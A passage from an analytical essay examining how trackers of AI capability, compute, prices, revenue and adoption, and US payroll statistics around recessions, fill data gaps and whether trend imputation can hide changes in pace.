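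METR does not fill the gaps between the models it measures. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR, which has limited staff, skips some releases. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

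When a tracker leaves a gap, readers tend to fill it themselves by extending the trend. Cotra, who now works at METR, has described doing this with a chart that contained no trend imputation. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within two months, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

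### When models outgrow the tasks

The time horizon is most reliable when it falls in the middle of the range of task lengths. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them, which makes the result very sensitive to small differences.

For example, suppose a test's longest tasks are 31 that take eight hours each, and that a model's odds of success halve each time the length of the task doubles. A model that passes 24 of the 31 has odds of 24 to 7, or about 3.4 to 1, so its odds are even at 3.4 times eight hours, which gives it a time horizon of 27 hours. A model that passes 27 has odds of 27 to 4 and a time horizon of 54 hours, so three more passes double the estimate. A model that passes all 31 has no finite time horizon.

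The estimate also depends on how fast the odds fall. If they drop by 40% instead of half with each doubling, the model with 27 passes has a time horizon of about 107 hours, not 54. Tasks that are all too easy provide little evidence about which figure is right.

METR's real data have the same weakness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the extra tasks, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6 then approached the limit of what the new tasks could measure, which is why its interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart gained no more points until the update in November, more than six months later.

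An interval this wide makes a speed-up and a slowdown equally hard to see. If time horizons double every four months, a model at the top of the interval, with a 66-hour horizon, would be about 15 months of progress ahead of one at the bottom, with a 5-hour horizon.

The human completion times also have gaps, which METR fills with expert judgement. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get enough valid human attempts. Among the long tasks, METR had measured times for only 5 of 31. The experts are estimating fixed quantities, so their estimates don't depend on any assumption about the pace of AI progress. But only the latest models are good enough for the long tasks to matter much. If experts consistently guess too high, the newest models will look better than they are, and the chart could show a speed-up that didn't happen.

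*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for time horizons 14% wider, and counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring for spotting a change of pace. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could bias the doubling time, but the data needed to check this aren't public.

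In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would look like a burst of progress as time horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes, followed by a slowdown.

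### METR's update of November 2026

In its November 20, 2026 update, METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer ones. It also added more open-ended tasks that need judgement, Newsroom America reported. The longer tasks put the 50% point back inside the range METR has tested, so the estimate depends less on extending a curve. But they are also the most expensive tasks to time people on, which makes expert guesses harder to avoid.

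The open-ended tasks address a gap that longer tasks alone can't fill. Most of METR's earlier tasks had answers that a computer could check, and developers find it easier to train models on such problems. Models did worse on the new tasks. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

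Anyone who had filled in the missing judgement scores from the coding scores would have been too optimistic. This is the same error as in the example of the five tests, except that here the missing scores are for the weaker skill. Trend imputation has a problem here too, because a trend fitted to coding tasks doesn't show how quickly judgement is improving. METR now needs several rounds of results on the new tasks before anyone can say whether progress in judgement is speeding up or slowing down.

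Kinniment and colleagues also include an index called MCI, which has its own statistical model. Whether MCI could lag depends on that model's inputs. If it uses only AI models' results on tasks, as Epoch AI's index does, it can't pull new scores towards a past trend, though it still wouldn't measure skills that its tasks don't cover. If it also uses release dates, it could pull scores towards the trend.

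### Undisclosed training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Analysts can work it out from the hardware. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of capacity, and each chip is capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. They can also work it out from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Both methods use facts about the model itself, so a sudden change in a developer's spending shows up in the result.

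When a developer discloses none of these facts, an analyst can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models of similar ability whose compute is known. This method is called cross-sectional imputation. The analyst can also use trend imputation, which assumes that the developer's compute kept growing at its past rate, but this would hide the changes in pace that a compute tracker is meant to detect. A compute series is therefore only as up to date as the evidence behind its newest entries, and readers need to know which method produced each entry.

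Inferring compute from scores can also hide improvements in efficiency. Ho and colleagues combined their ability scores with data on training compute, and estimated that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less compute each year. A calculation like this would be partly circular if some of the compute figures came from ability scores. If developers suddenly became much better at training models with little compute, an analyst using the old relationship would see a strong model, assume that it had taken a lot of compute, and miss the improvement.

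### Why the gaps cluster at the frontier

Evaluators have had the least time to test the newest models, and the results they do have are less likely to count. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with the score of 174 that Bogaart and colleagues reported for Claude Fable 5.2 should get more than 99% on ARC-AGI and about 90% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI result would be too high to count towards the four mid-range scores that Epoch AI requires, and the WeirdML result would be borderline. A weaker model released on the same day could qualify with results from much older tests.

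Near-perfect scores also make the result depend on technical choices. Epoch AI's method can't handle a score of exactly 1, so Epoch AI changes it to 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this step affects the index. The strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so the change is most likely to affect them.

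Famous models probably get enough scores sooner than models that fewer people rush to test, such as those from little-known developers. The index could therefore miss a breakthrough from a little-known developer for a while. Once the model had enough scores, Epoch AI would plot it at its release date, so the chart would later show no sign of the delay.

Developers also choose which results to publish, and have reason to prefer good ones. Suppose a model has taken ten equally informative tests. The four results its developer reports imply an ability of 160, and the six unreported results imply 150. The index shows 160, but the full results would give 154. Selective reporting therefore inflates scores, which makes it more likely to hide a slowdown than a speed-up.

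Epoch AI limits this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. Only 14 of its 59 benchmarks rely on developers' reports, and most of those are older tests that no longer challenge the best models, such as the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K. Cherry-picking should therefore distort the early part of the index more than the frontier. Independent testing doesn't prevent developers from training models specifically to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

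Public charts leave out unreleased models, which may be the strongest, even when outsiders have tested them. METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026* describes how METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report. However, METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and the estimate is sound.

If companies always waited the same time before releasing a model, every tracker would be late by that amount but would show the right pace. If the wait changes, the pace is wrong too. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and a better one in April. It releases the first in March, after a two-month wait, and the second in September, after a five-month wait. The models were finished three months apart but released six months apart, so progress appears half as fast as it was. If a company starts releasing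 models sooner after finishing them, progress falsely appears to speed up. No method of filling in missing benchmark scores can correct this, because what's missing is the date the company finished the model.

The table lists the main gaps, how each tracker handles them, and how they could delay evidence of a change of pace.

| Tracker | Type of gap | Filling method | Exposure to lag |
|---|---|---|---|
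| Epoch Capabilities Index | Tests that a model hasn't taken | Cross-sectional: one ability number fitted to the scores that exist | Low for a general change of pace; high if the change appears only on untaken tests |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models with too few useful scores | None; Epoch AI omits them | Probably short for a prominent model, possibly much longer for others |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Models awaiting evaluation | An estimate, by an unclear method | High if the estimate uses past gains, lower if it uses the model's own results |
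| METR time horizons | Models not yet measured | None; METR leaves a space | Weeks for a normal evaluation; over six months in 2026 |
| METR time horizons | Tasks too easy for the best models | The fitted curve, extended beyond the tasks | High, because the intervals become too wide to show a change |
| METR time horizons | Human times for long tasks | Expert estimates | Little direct lag, but errors could create a false change of pace |
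| Training-compute estimates | Figures that developers keep private | Hardware or model size if known; otherwise inference from scores or past growth | High only for entries based on past growth |
| All public capability trackers | Unreleased models | None | As long as the company waits, with a false change of pace if the wait changes |

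## How trackers of AI use, prices and economic effect handle late data

Trackers of AI adoption, prices and economic effects rarely fill gaps in their data with the recent trend, although doing so would seem fairly safe because most of the missing figures eventually arrive. Their readers do fill gaps this way, especially for company revenue. The trackers can still miss a change of pace because of the baseline they use, the new products they leave out, or a change in the question they ask.

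### The Takeoff Tracker's flat baseline

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker covers twelve US series. "Takeoff" means explosive economic growth driven by AI. The tracker includes three of the six signs that Nordhaus proposed. The lab left out two others because regularly updated estimates are hard to get, and the third, the ratio of capital to output, because a takeoff could push it in either direction. The table gives the ratings from June 2026.

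| Indicator | Rating | Lab's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| 10-year real interest rate | Neutral | High, but within the historical range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continues its historical rise |
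| Capital's share across the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's share across the supply chain, highest sector | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment | Mild | Back at its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continues its historical rise |
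| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slight uptick |

The lab tests each series in four steps:

1. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It allows for autocorrelated errors, which means that a value above the line tends to come right after another one above it. For shares, it first applies a transformation that removes the limits at 0% and 100%.
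2. It simulates many artificial histories from this line and refits the line to each one, so that the final range allows for doubt about the line itself.
3. It simulates values for the years after 2019. It centers them on the line's value in 2010 and does not let the line continue.
4. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations and applies the 80th- and 95th-percentile thresholds for mild and strong evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts against a takeoff.

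None of these steps fills in a missing value, so the lab in effect carries a series' rating forward until an agency publishes new data. However, the first official estimates of GDP contain trend projections, which could affect the output and productivity rows. The one-year average also causes some delay, even with complete data. If a growth rate jumps from 2% to 3%, the average is 2.5% after six months.

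Because the lab stops fitting the line in 2019, the AI boom can't become part of what the tracker treats as normal. If the lab refitted the line every year, the line would gradually bend toward any new pace, and a speed-up would stop looking unusual. The lab also holds the line flat from 2010, so that the persistence of an old trend counts as evidence and a series that was falling before 2019 has to climb back up before it counts in favor of a takeoff.

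The drawback of this choice is that a "strong" rating describes a series' level, not its pace. According to the lab's notes, both series rated "strong" are only continuing an earlier rise.

For example, suppose a share was 30% in 2010 and rose by 0.3 points a year, and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points. (This leaves out the transformation in step 1.) With the flat baseline, the share counts as strong evidence once it passes about 33.3%, which happens in 2021 even though its pace hasn't changed. The table shows three paths the share could take after that, and how the rating would differ if the lab extended the old trend.

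| Path of the share | Value in 2026 | Rating, flat baseline | Rating, extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rise continues | 34.8% | Strong | Neutral |
| Rise doubles from 2022 | 36.0% | Strong | Neutral |
| Rise stops in 2022 | 33.6% | Strong | Neutral |

Neither baseline distinguishes the speed-up from the slowdown by 2026. With the extended trend, the speed-up would take about five and a half years to reach the mild category. With the flat baseline, it could never change the rating, because the share was already in the top category. To see whether the pace has changed, a reader has to look at the slope of the chart.

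For a series that used to fall, the flat baseline is the harder of the two to exceed. If the same share had fallen by 0.3 points a year until 2019 and then risen by 0.6, it would need four and a half years to return to its 2010 level. The choice of baseline matters less for growth rates because they usually have little long-run trend, so the two baselines nearly coincide.

### Prices of models that are new this month

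Price indexes have a gap that later data cannot fill. A model released in September has no August price, so there is no price change to measure between the two months. A matched-model index, a common method in official statistics, avoids this problem by comparing only products that were on sale in both months, so a new model enters the comparison in its second month.

Suppose an AI model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) all year. In June, its developer releases a model that does twice as much for buyers at the same price, which halves the price of a given amount of capability. The matched-model index shows no change in June, when it covers only the old model, or in July, when the new one joins, because it compares each model's price with that same model's earlier price, and both stay at $10.

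Leaving the new model out amounts to assuming that its price moved like the prices of models already on sale. This is cross-sectional imputation with a bad comparison group, because developers mostly deliver improvements through new models and seldom change the prices of old ones. Late data would eventually correct a trend-filled value, but nothing corrects this error, and each new release adds to it.

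Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much this matters. The study links 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, many recovered from archived web pages, to a capability scale based on benchmark scores. Zhu built a hedonic index by estimating how strongly price depends on capability among the models on sale, and then how the price of a fixed level of capability changed from month to month.

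From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The quality-adjusted fall ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 log points, depending on how Zhu treated measurement error and whether the scale included six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

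The index fell in steps, when new models arrived, with half of the fall in February and September 2025. In each of the three months with the largest changes, models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002 log points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the Consumer Price Index, without this kind of adjustment. Brookings' *Counting AI* similarly criticizes the price measures behind GDP as often too coarse or slow-moving to capture gains in software quality. If official price measures fall too slowly, official figures understate output growth, and so do the output and productivity series in the Takeoff Tracker.

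Trend imputation could also have hidden a change of pace in the quality-adjusted price index. The index fell by 0.81 log points from February to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 over the next seven months, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. A tracker that filled those seven months with the 2025 pace would have shown prices dropping by another 40%. The slowdown may not last, since a series that falls in steps will have flat stretches while buyers wait for the next cheap model.

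The newest data can also be misleading. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), published in August, estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, against 0.10 for matched models. August was the newest month in the data and the only one with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. New listings replaced almost all the July ones that month. The 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero, but the index fell by about a third in August. Zhu concluded that the drop came from the change of source and ended the revised series in July. In this case, filling in August from the trend would have been more accurate.

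Zhu left 601 gaps in the price record blank but carried data backward in a separate estimate of the price per completed task. This estimate depends on how many tokens each model uses per task, which Artificial Analysis measured in July or August 2026. Zhu applied those counts to every earlier month, so the series can't show changes in a given model's token use. Its intervals are wide enough to be consistent with either a rise or a fall in this price, and the revised paper withdrew an earlier finding that the price per task had stopped falling.

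### Company revenue between disclosures

Private AI companies don't publish monthly accounts. Epoch AI's database had 74 revenue reports as of autumn 2026. For nearly all of them, it records the date the figure refers to, the date the report came out and how confident Epoch AI is in it. The database leaves the months between reports empty.

Readers fill these gaps themselves, and so do Epoch AI's analysts when they look ahead. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of the year if it kept growing at its recent rate of 3.2 times a year. This turned out about right. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a combined $30 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, leaving about $21 billion for OpenAI.

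The same method did badly when growth sped up. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year since first reaching $1 billion. It warned that extending such a trend was aggressive because growth this fast often slows, and noted that Anthropic's might already have slowed to sevenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, Anthropic would have gone from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to about $34 billion by the end of July. According to You and Bye, it reportedly reached $65 billion.

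OpenAI's revenue then showed a possible slowdown. Annualized revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion in August 2026, and in late September news outlets reported about $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reported in October that the real figure was $50 billion. At the end of November, revenue was still roughly $50 billion, about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

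The drop from $70 billion to $50 billion came from a difference in accounting, not from lower sales. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. A chart of all the figures would have shown revenue jumping by up to 75% in a month and then falling by 29%, though neither happened. Epoch AI's database avoids this by recording that the $50 billion figure replaces the earlier one.

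The two flat months, unlike the accounting difference, could be a change of pace. An observer who started from $50 billion at the end of September and assumed that revenue was still tripling every year would have estimated $60 billion for the end of November, which is $10 billion too high. Starting from $70 billion would have given $84 billion, which is $34 billion too high. Of that error, $10 billion comes from extending the trend and $24 billion from the accounting difference. OpenAI may have made a similar projection, since a 20% shortfall implies that it expected about $62 billion.

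It is too early to call this a lasting slowdown. The figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Customers may also have moved to competitors, so total spending on AI may not have slowed. For this reason, You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together. They estimate that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but they warn that the dates are too uncertain to take this literally. At the 7.5-fold annual growth they estimate for 2026, misdating a report by one month is equivalent to an 18% error in revenue.

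Another problem is that annualized revenue can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as income from active subscriptions combined with a yearly projection of recent usage. The choice of period affects how soon the figure shows a slowdown. Suppose monthly sales grow at a rate that would triple them in a year until September and then stay flat. Annualized revenue based on the latest month would stop growing at once, but if it were based on the latest three months, it would still rise by 9% between September and November, because the lower sales of July and August would be dropping out of the average.

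### Business adoption

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers all employer businesses outside farming and produces new data every two weeks, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Few official statistics come out this often, so the survey should quickly show a change of pace. Its main weakness is that the bureau changed a question.

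From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Many firms use AI only for other work, such as hiring or accounting. In November 2025, the bureau changed the question to ask about use "in any business function". Reported use almost doubled, according to TechInformed. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts reported use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

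On a chart that doesn't mark the change in wording, the jump it causes would look like the biggest surge in adoption so far. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, the writer Dror Poleg looked for a real acceleration using only answers to the old question. He found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He calls this finding exploratory because he used the data to choose the date of the break. The old series ends on October 5, 2025, so it can't show whether that pace continued.

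The new question began on November 17, 2025, about six weeks after the last answers to the old one. Poleg shows the two wordings separately and leaves the break visible. A tracker could instead produce a continuous line by assuming that adoption kept growing by 4.4 points a year, which would attribute half a point of the jump to growth during those six weeks and the rest to the wording. This is trend imputation, and if adoption had surged in those weeks, the tracker would have attributed the surge to the wording. The bureau could have separated growth from the effect of the wording by asking different firms different versions of the question for a few months. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, approves of the new wording, but its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Census economist who opposed it because it meant "starting all over again".

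The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Their answers could help fill a gap because, unlike a trend, they contain current information. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use reached that level by the end of June. But plans can also miss a change of pace. TechInformed reports that adoption at first ran below expectations, then grew faster than firms had expected, before the two came closer together in late 2025.

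The Ramp AI Index, which uses private data, gives different results. Each month it measures AI adoption from the payments of more than 85,000 US firms that use Ramp's services. The table compares it with the Census survey.

| | Census Bureau survey | Ramp AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All employer businesses outside farming | More than 85,000 Ramp customers |
| What counts as adoption | The firm reports using AI in the last two weeks | The firm pays for AI |
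| Frequency | Every two weeks | Monthly, with some weekly spending data |
| Change of method | New question in November 2025 | New measures and method in June 2026 |
| Adoption in March 2026 | 18.9% | 50.4% |

Both March figures come from Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a representative sample, which probably explains part of the gap. Its index also misses firms that use only free tools. In September 2026, Ramp put adoption at 55.9%, up 12.1 points in a year but 0.6 points in a month. At that monthly rate, adoption would rise about 7 points in a year, which could be the start of a slowdown or just noise.

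Ramp's index uses payment records, so it has no missed survey rounds, but annual subscriptions still leave gaps. If an index counts a firm as a user for the eleven months after it pays, it is carrying forward the last observation. A firm that stops using AI in February would then count as an adopter until its renewal date, and a wave of cancellations would show up late. If the index counts firms only in months when they pay, it will miss many real users.

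Private surveys can also detect changes sooner by running more often. Gallup asked US workers about AI once a year from 2023 and switched to quarterly questions in 2025, according to Brookings. A change that began just after an annual survey could go unseen for nearly a year, compared with nearly three months if the survey were quarterly.

The share of firms using AI becomes less informative as it rises. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains that the company added measures such as spending per employee in June 2026 because the share was "rapidly approaching 100%". Among firms that pay for AI, the median firm spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend a median of about $9,570. If thousands of firms went from the lower level of spending to the higher one, total spending on AI would rise sharply but the adoption rate would not change.

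## Job and output statistics around recessions

The argument's fourth premise, that economic statistics built on past trends have lagged at recessions, is partly right. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the first estimates of US jobs and output showed the downturn at about the right time but made it look much milder than it was. Estimates used to fill gaps in the data caused most of the error in the job figures and at most about half of the error in the output figures.

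### How the payroll survey handles new and closed firms

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of US jobs each month from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. According to BLS's *CES Net Birth-Death Model*, these employers have about a quarter of all workers on nonfarm payrolls. In each industry, BLS calculates the employment growth rate of the firms that reported both this month and last month, then applies that rate to last month's job count.

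This method misses firms that have just opened or closed. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, explains that a new firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first worker. A firm that closes usually just stops answering, and so do some healthy firms. BLS makes two adjustments for this:

- Offsetting. BLS treats firms that stop reporting as if they were still open and growing as fast as the other firms in their industry. The jobs at closed firms, which no longer exist, then stand in for the jobs at new firms, which the survey can't see. This works because openings and closings usually involve similar numbers of jobs.
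- The birth-death forecast. New firms usually add somewhat more jobs than offsetting allows for. BLS forecasts this remainder with a statistical model fitted to about five years of past data.

Offsetting is cross-sectional imputation because it uses the same month's growth at other firms. For most of its history, the birth-death forecast was trend imputation because BLS based it only on past values of the remainder.

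Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs and the forecast for the remainder is 90. The table shows an ordinary month and a month in a downturn.

| | Ordinary month | Downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at firms that close | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Growth at surviving firms | +0.5% | −1.0% |
| Jobs at new firms | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| True number of jobs afterwards | 100,590 | 98,722 |
| Estimate after offsetting | 100,500 | 99,000 |
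| Published estimate, with the forecast | 100,590 | 99,090 |

In the downturn, the published figure shows a loss of 910 jobs, but the industry lost 1,278. The forecast should have been −278, but it stayed at +90 because nothing in the past data pointed to the change. The published figure still shows about 70% of the loss because the surviving firms reported their cuts straight away.

In its annual benchmark revision, BLS replaces its March estimate of payroll employment with a count based on the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file. It publishes the result eleven months later, in February. BLS also spreads the error evenly back over the eleven months before March and recalculates the later months.

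### The payroll figures in 2008 and 2009

On October 3, 2008, BLS made the case for the forecast in *How the Business Birth/Death Model Improves Payroll Employment Estimates*. The forecast had made the realignment smaller in each of the six years to March 2008. In the year to March 2005, for example, BLS lowered its count by 158,000 jobs, but without the forecast it would have had to raise it by 672,000. BLS also argued that the remainder hardly followed the business cycle. In the year to March 2002, total employment fell by 2 million, but the remainder fell only from 735,000 to 607,000.

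The table compares the forecasts with the remainders that BLS later calculated from tax records. A negative realignment means the published job count was too high.

| Year to March | Forecast remainder (thousands) | Actual remainder (thousands) | Realignment (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 635 | 718 | +203 |
| 2005 | 830 | 726 | −158 |
| 2006 | 880 | 1,122 | +752 |
| 2007 | 1,073 | 792 | −293 |
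| 2008 | 782 | 785 | −89 |
| 2009 | 711 | −68 | −902 |

The forecast lagged even before the recession. When the remainder jumped in the year to March 2006, the forecast was 242,000 too low. BLS forecast a much larger remainder for the next year, but the remainder had already fallen back, so the forecast was 281,000 too high, an error nearly as large as the whole realignment for 2007.

The first payroll figures showed almost no lag at the start of the recession that began in December 2007. They turned negative in 2007 at the same time as the revised figures, according to Justin Fox's *Is the Good Jobs Report Masking Bad News?* (Bloomberg Opinion). They became seriously wrong only some months into the recession. The realignment for March 2008, which covers the recession's first few months, lowered the job count by 89,000, or 0.1%, according to BLS's *CES Benchmark* (2009).

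The forecast failed the following year. Battista (2010), in *BLS Establishment Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2009 Benchmarks*, reports that tax records showed a loss of 5.77 million jobs in the year to March 2009, while the survey had shown 4.87 million, or 84% of that loss. The forecast had put the remainder at +711,000, but it was −68,000. This error of 779,000 jobs equals 86% of the realignment. Without the forecast, the realignment would have been about −191,000.

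BLS had based those forecasts on tax records that ended no later than March 2008, before the worst job losses. The error built up slowly at first, reaching 227,000 by September 2008 and 430,000 by December, then grew by another 215,000 in January 2009 alone. Battista found no sign that missing survey responses caused the error, since the share of participating firms that returned their forms had risen.

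The realignment also made the worst losses harder to date. Compared with the tax records, the survey's year-on-year figures overstated employment by 188,000 jobs in December 2008 and by 902,000 in March 2009, so most of the gap opened in those three months. But BLS spreads the error as if it had built up steadily, which puts about 680,000 of it before the end of December. The revised history therefore shows some of the losses too early. Interpolation causes the same kind of dating error when a series changes pace between two known values.

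BLS published a preliminary estimate of the error in October 2009. CEPR's *Decreased Jobs and Hours Push Economy Back to 1997 Hours Level* (2009) gives it as 824,000 jobs. By the time BLS made the final correction in February 2010, the old trend had affected another nine months of data. According to BLS's *Introduction of Quarterly Birth-Death Model Updates in the Establishment Survey*, the first forecasts for April to December 2009 added 990,000 jobs, which BLS later cut to 585,000. The next year's realignment was also large, and CNN Money (2010) reported that the model had added 336,000 jobs over the twelve months it covered.

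Some forecasters tried to correct the figures by subtracting the birth-death forecast. When BLS reported a loss of 345,000 jobs for May 2009, they put the true loss at about 565,000. After all revisions, it was 344,000. Fox explains that they erred partly by subtracting a forecast with no seasonal adjustment from a seasonally adjusted total. By then, the survey's estimate of the monthly job change was also close to correct again, though its estimate of the total number of jobs was still much too high.

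### How BLS changed the model

BLS first responded in 2011 by updating the forecast every quarter instead of once a year. It had sometimes been forecasting 21 months past its latest tax data, and the change limited this to 12 months. BLS estimated that quarterly updates would have reduced the later correction to the April–December 2009 forecasts from 405,000 jobs to 145,000. For the same months of 2008, when the tax records did not yet show the recession, they would have slightly increased the correction, from 180,000 to 183,000.

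In March 2020, businesses closed so quickly that a forecast from past data was useless. BLS's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes two changes BLS made from then until September 2021.

The first change was to offsetting. BLS normally leaves out firms that report zero employees. During the pandemic, it counted part of the job losses at these firms when more of them reported zero than was usual for the month. It also counted part of the job gains at reopening firms when unusually many reopened.

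Second, BLS added the current month's growth rate among surveyed firms to the forecast model as an explanatory variable. If those firms were cutting jobs, the forecast for new and closed firms could adjust immediately, before tax records were available.

The total job count was accurate afterwards. BLS (2025) lists a revision of −121,000 for March 2020 and only −7,000 for March 2021. However, the 2021 revision was small because large errors in different industries cancelled out. The survey counted 572,000 too many jobs in leisure and hospitality, 307,000 too few in trade, transportation and utilities, and 249,000 too few in government. According to Decker, BLS research later found that the changes greatly reduced the overall error but made it larger in some industries.

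BLS dropped both changes in October 2021, and it says the forecast has had persistent and fairly large errors since the 2020 realignment. In February 2025, it used current survey growth again, but only to recalculate April to October 2024. BLS said then that its monthly schedule left too little time to use the method for new figures. It has since solved that problem, and in *Upcoming Changes to the Establishment Survey Birth-Death Model* (2025) it announced that the method would become part of every month's estimate, starting with the data for January 2026.

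BLS has therefore made the change to the forecast standard, but not the special treatment of firms reporting zero employees, which it found unnecessary with the new model. The imputation used to rely only on past trends. It now also uses current growth at surveyed firms, through the historical link between that growth and the remainder.

The early results are good. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the realignment for March 2026 at −79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, compared with an average of 0.2% over the past ten years. This is again partly luck, since the error for private employers alone was larger, at −178,000. The method has also not yet been tested in a slump like that of 2008. Decker warns that it might exaggerate random monthly movements in the survey, the usual drawback of replacing a smooth trend with current data.

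### Monthly revisions at turning points

BLS also revises each month's job figure twice over the next two months, as late survey forms come in. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* gives recent response rates of a little over 55% for the first figure, about 91% for the second and over 93% for the third. These rates leave out firms that refused to take part or stopped responding long ago.

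Until late reports arrive, BLS in effect assumes that the missing firms are like those that have reported. Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, has argued that this works well in normal times but fails at a turning point, when many firms are switching from hiring to cutting. She expects revisions at such times to be larger, to follow the business cycle, and to be correlated from month to month. If so, cross-sectional imputation would also cause a lag, because the firms that report late would differ from those that report on time.

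Quinlan and Pinheiro (2025), in the Cleveland Fed study *BLS Payroll Revisions*, compared the first and third payroll figures for each month, going back to 1979, with the official dates of recessions. Revisions tended to follow the business cycle and to be more correlated around recessions, but they were a poor warning of recessions. Many large revisions were not followed by one. The correlation usually became statistically significant only after a recession had begun, and it never became significant around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. It did become significant in August 2003 and April 2024, when there was no recession.

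In data from September 1981 onward, large downward revisions (those in the lowest tenth) were a statistically significant signal of recession only for the next month. They had seemed at first to signal a recession within the next eight months, but that result depended heavily on the 1980 recession. Quinlan and Pinheiro also trained a model on data up to 1998 to test whether the correlation of revisions could predict later recessions, and it missed all three.

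Several indicators were then scored on how well each separates recession months from other months. The score is the chance that the indicator correctly ranks a randomly chosen recession month against a randomly chosen expansion month, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Current month | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
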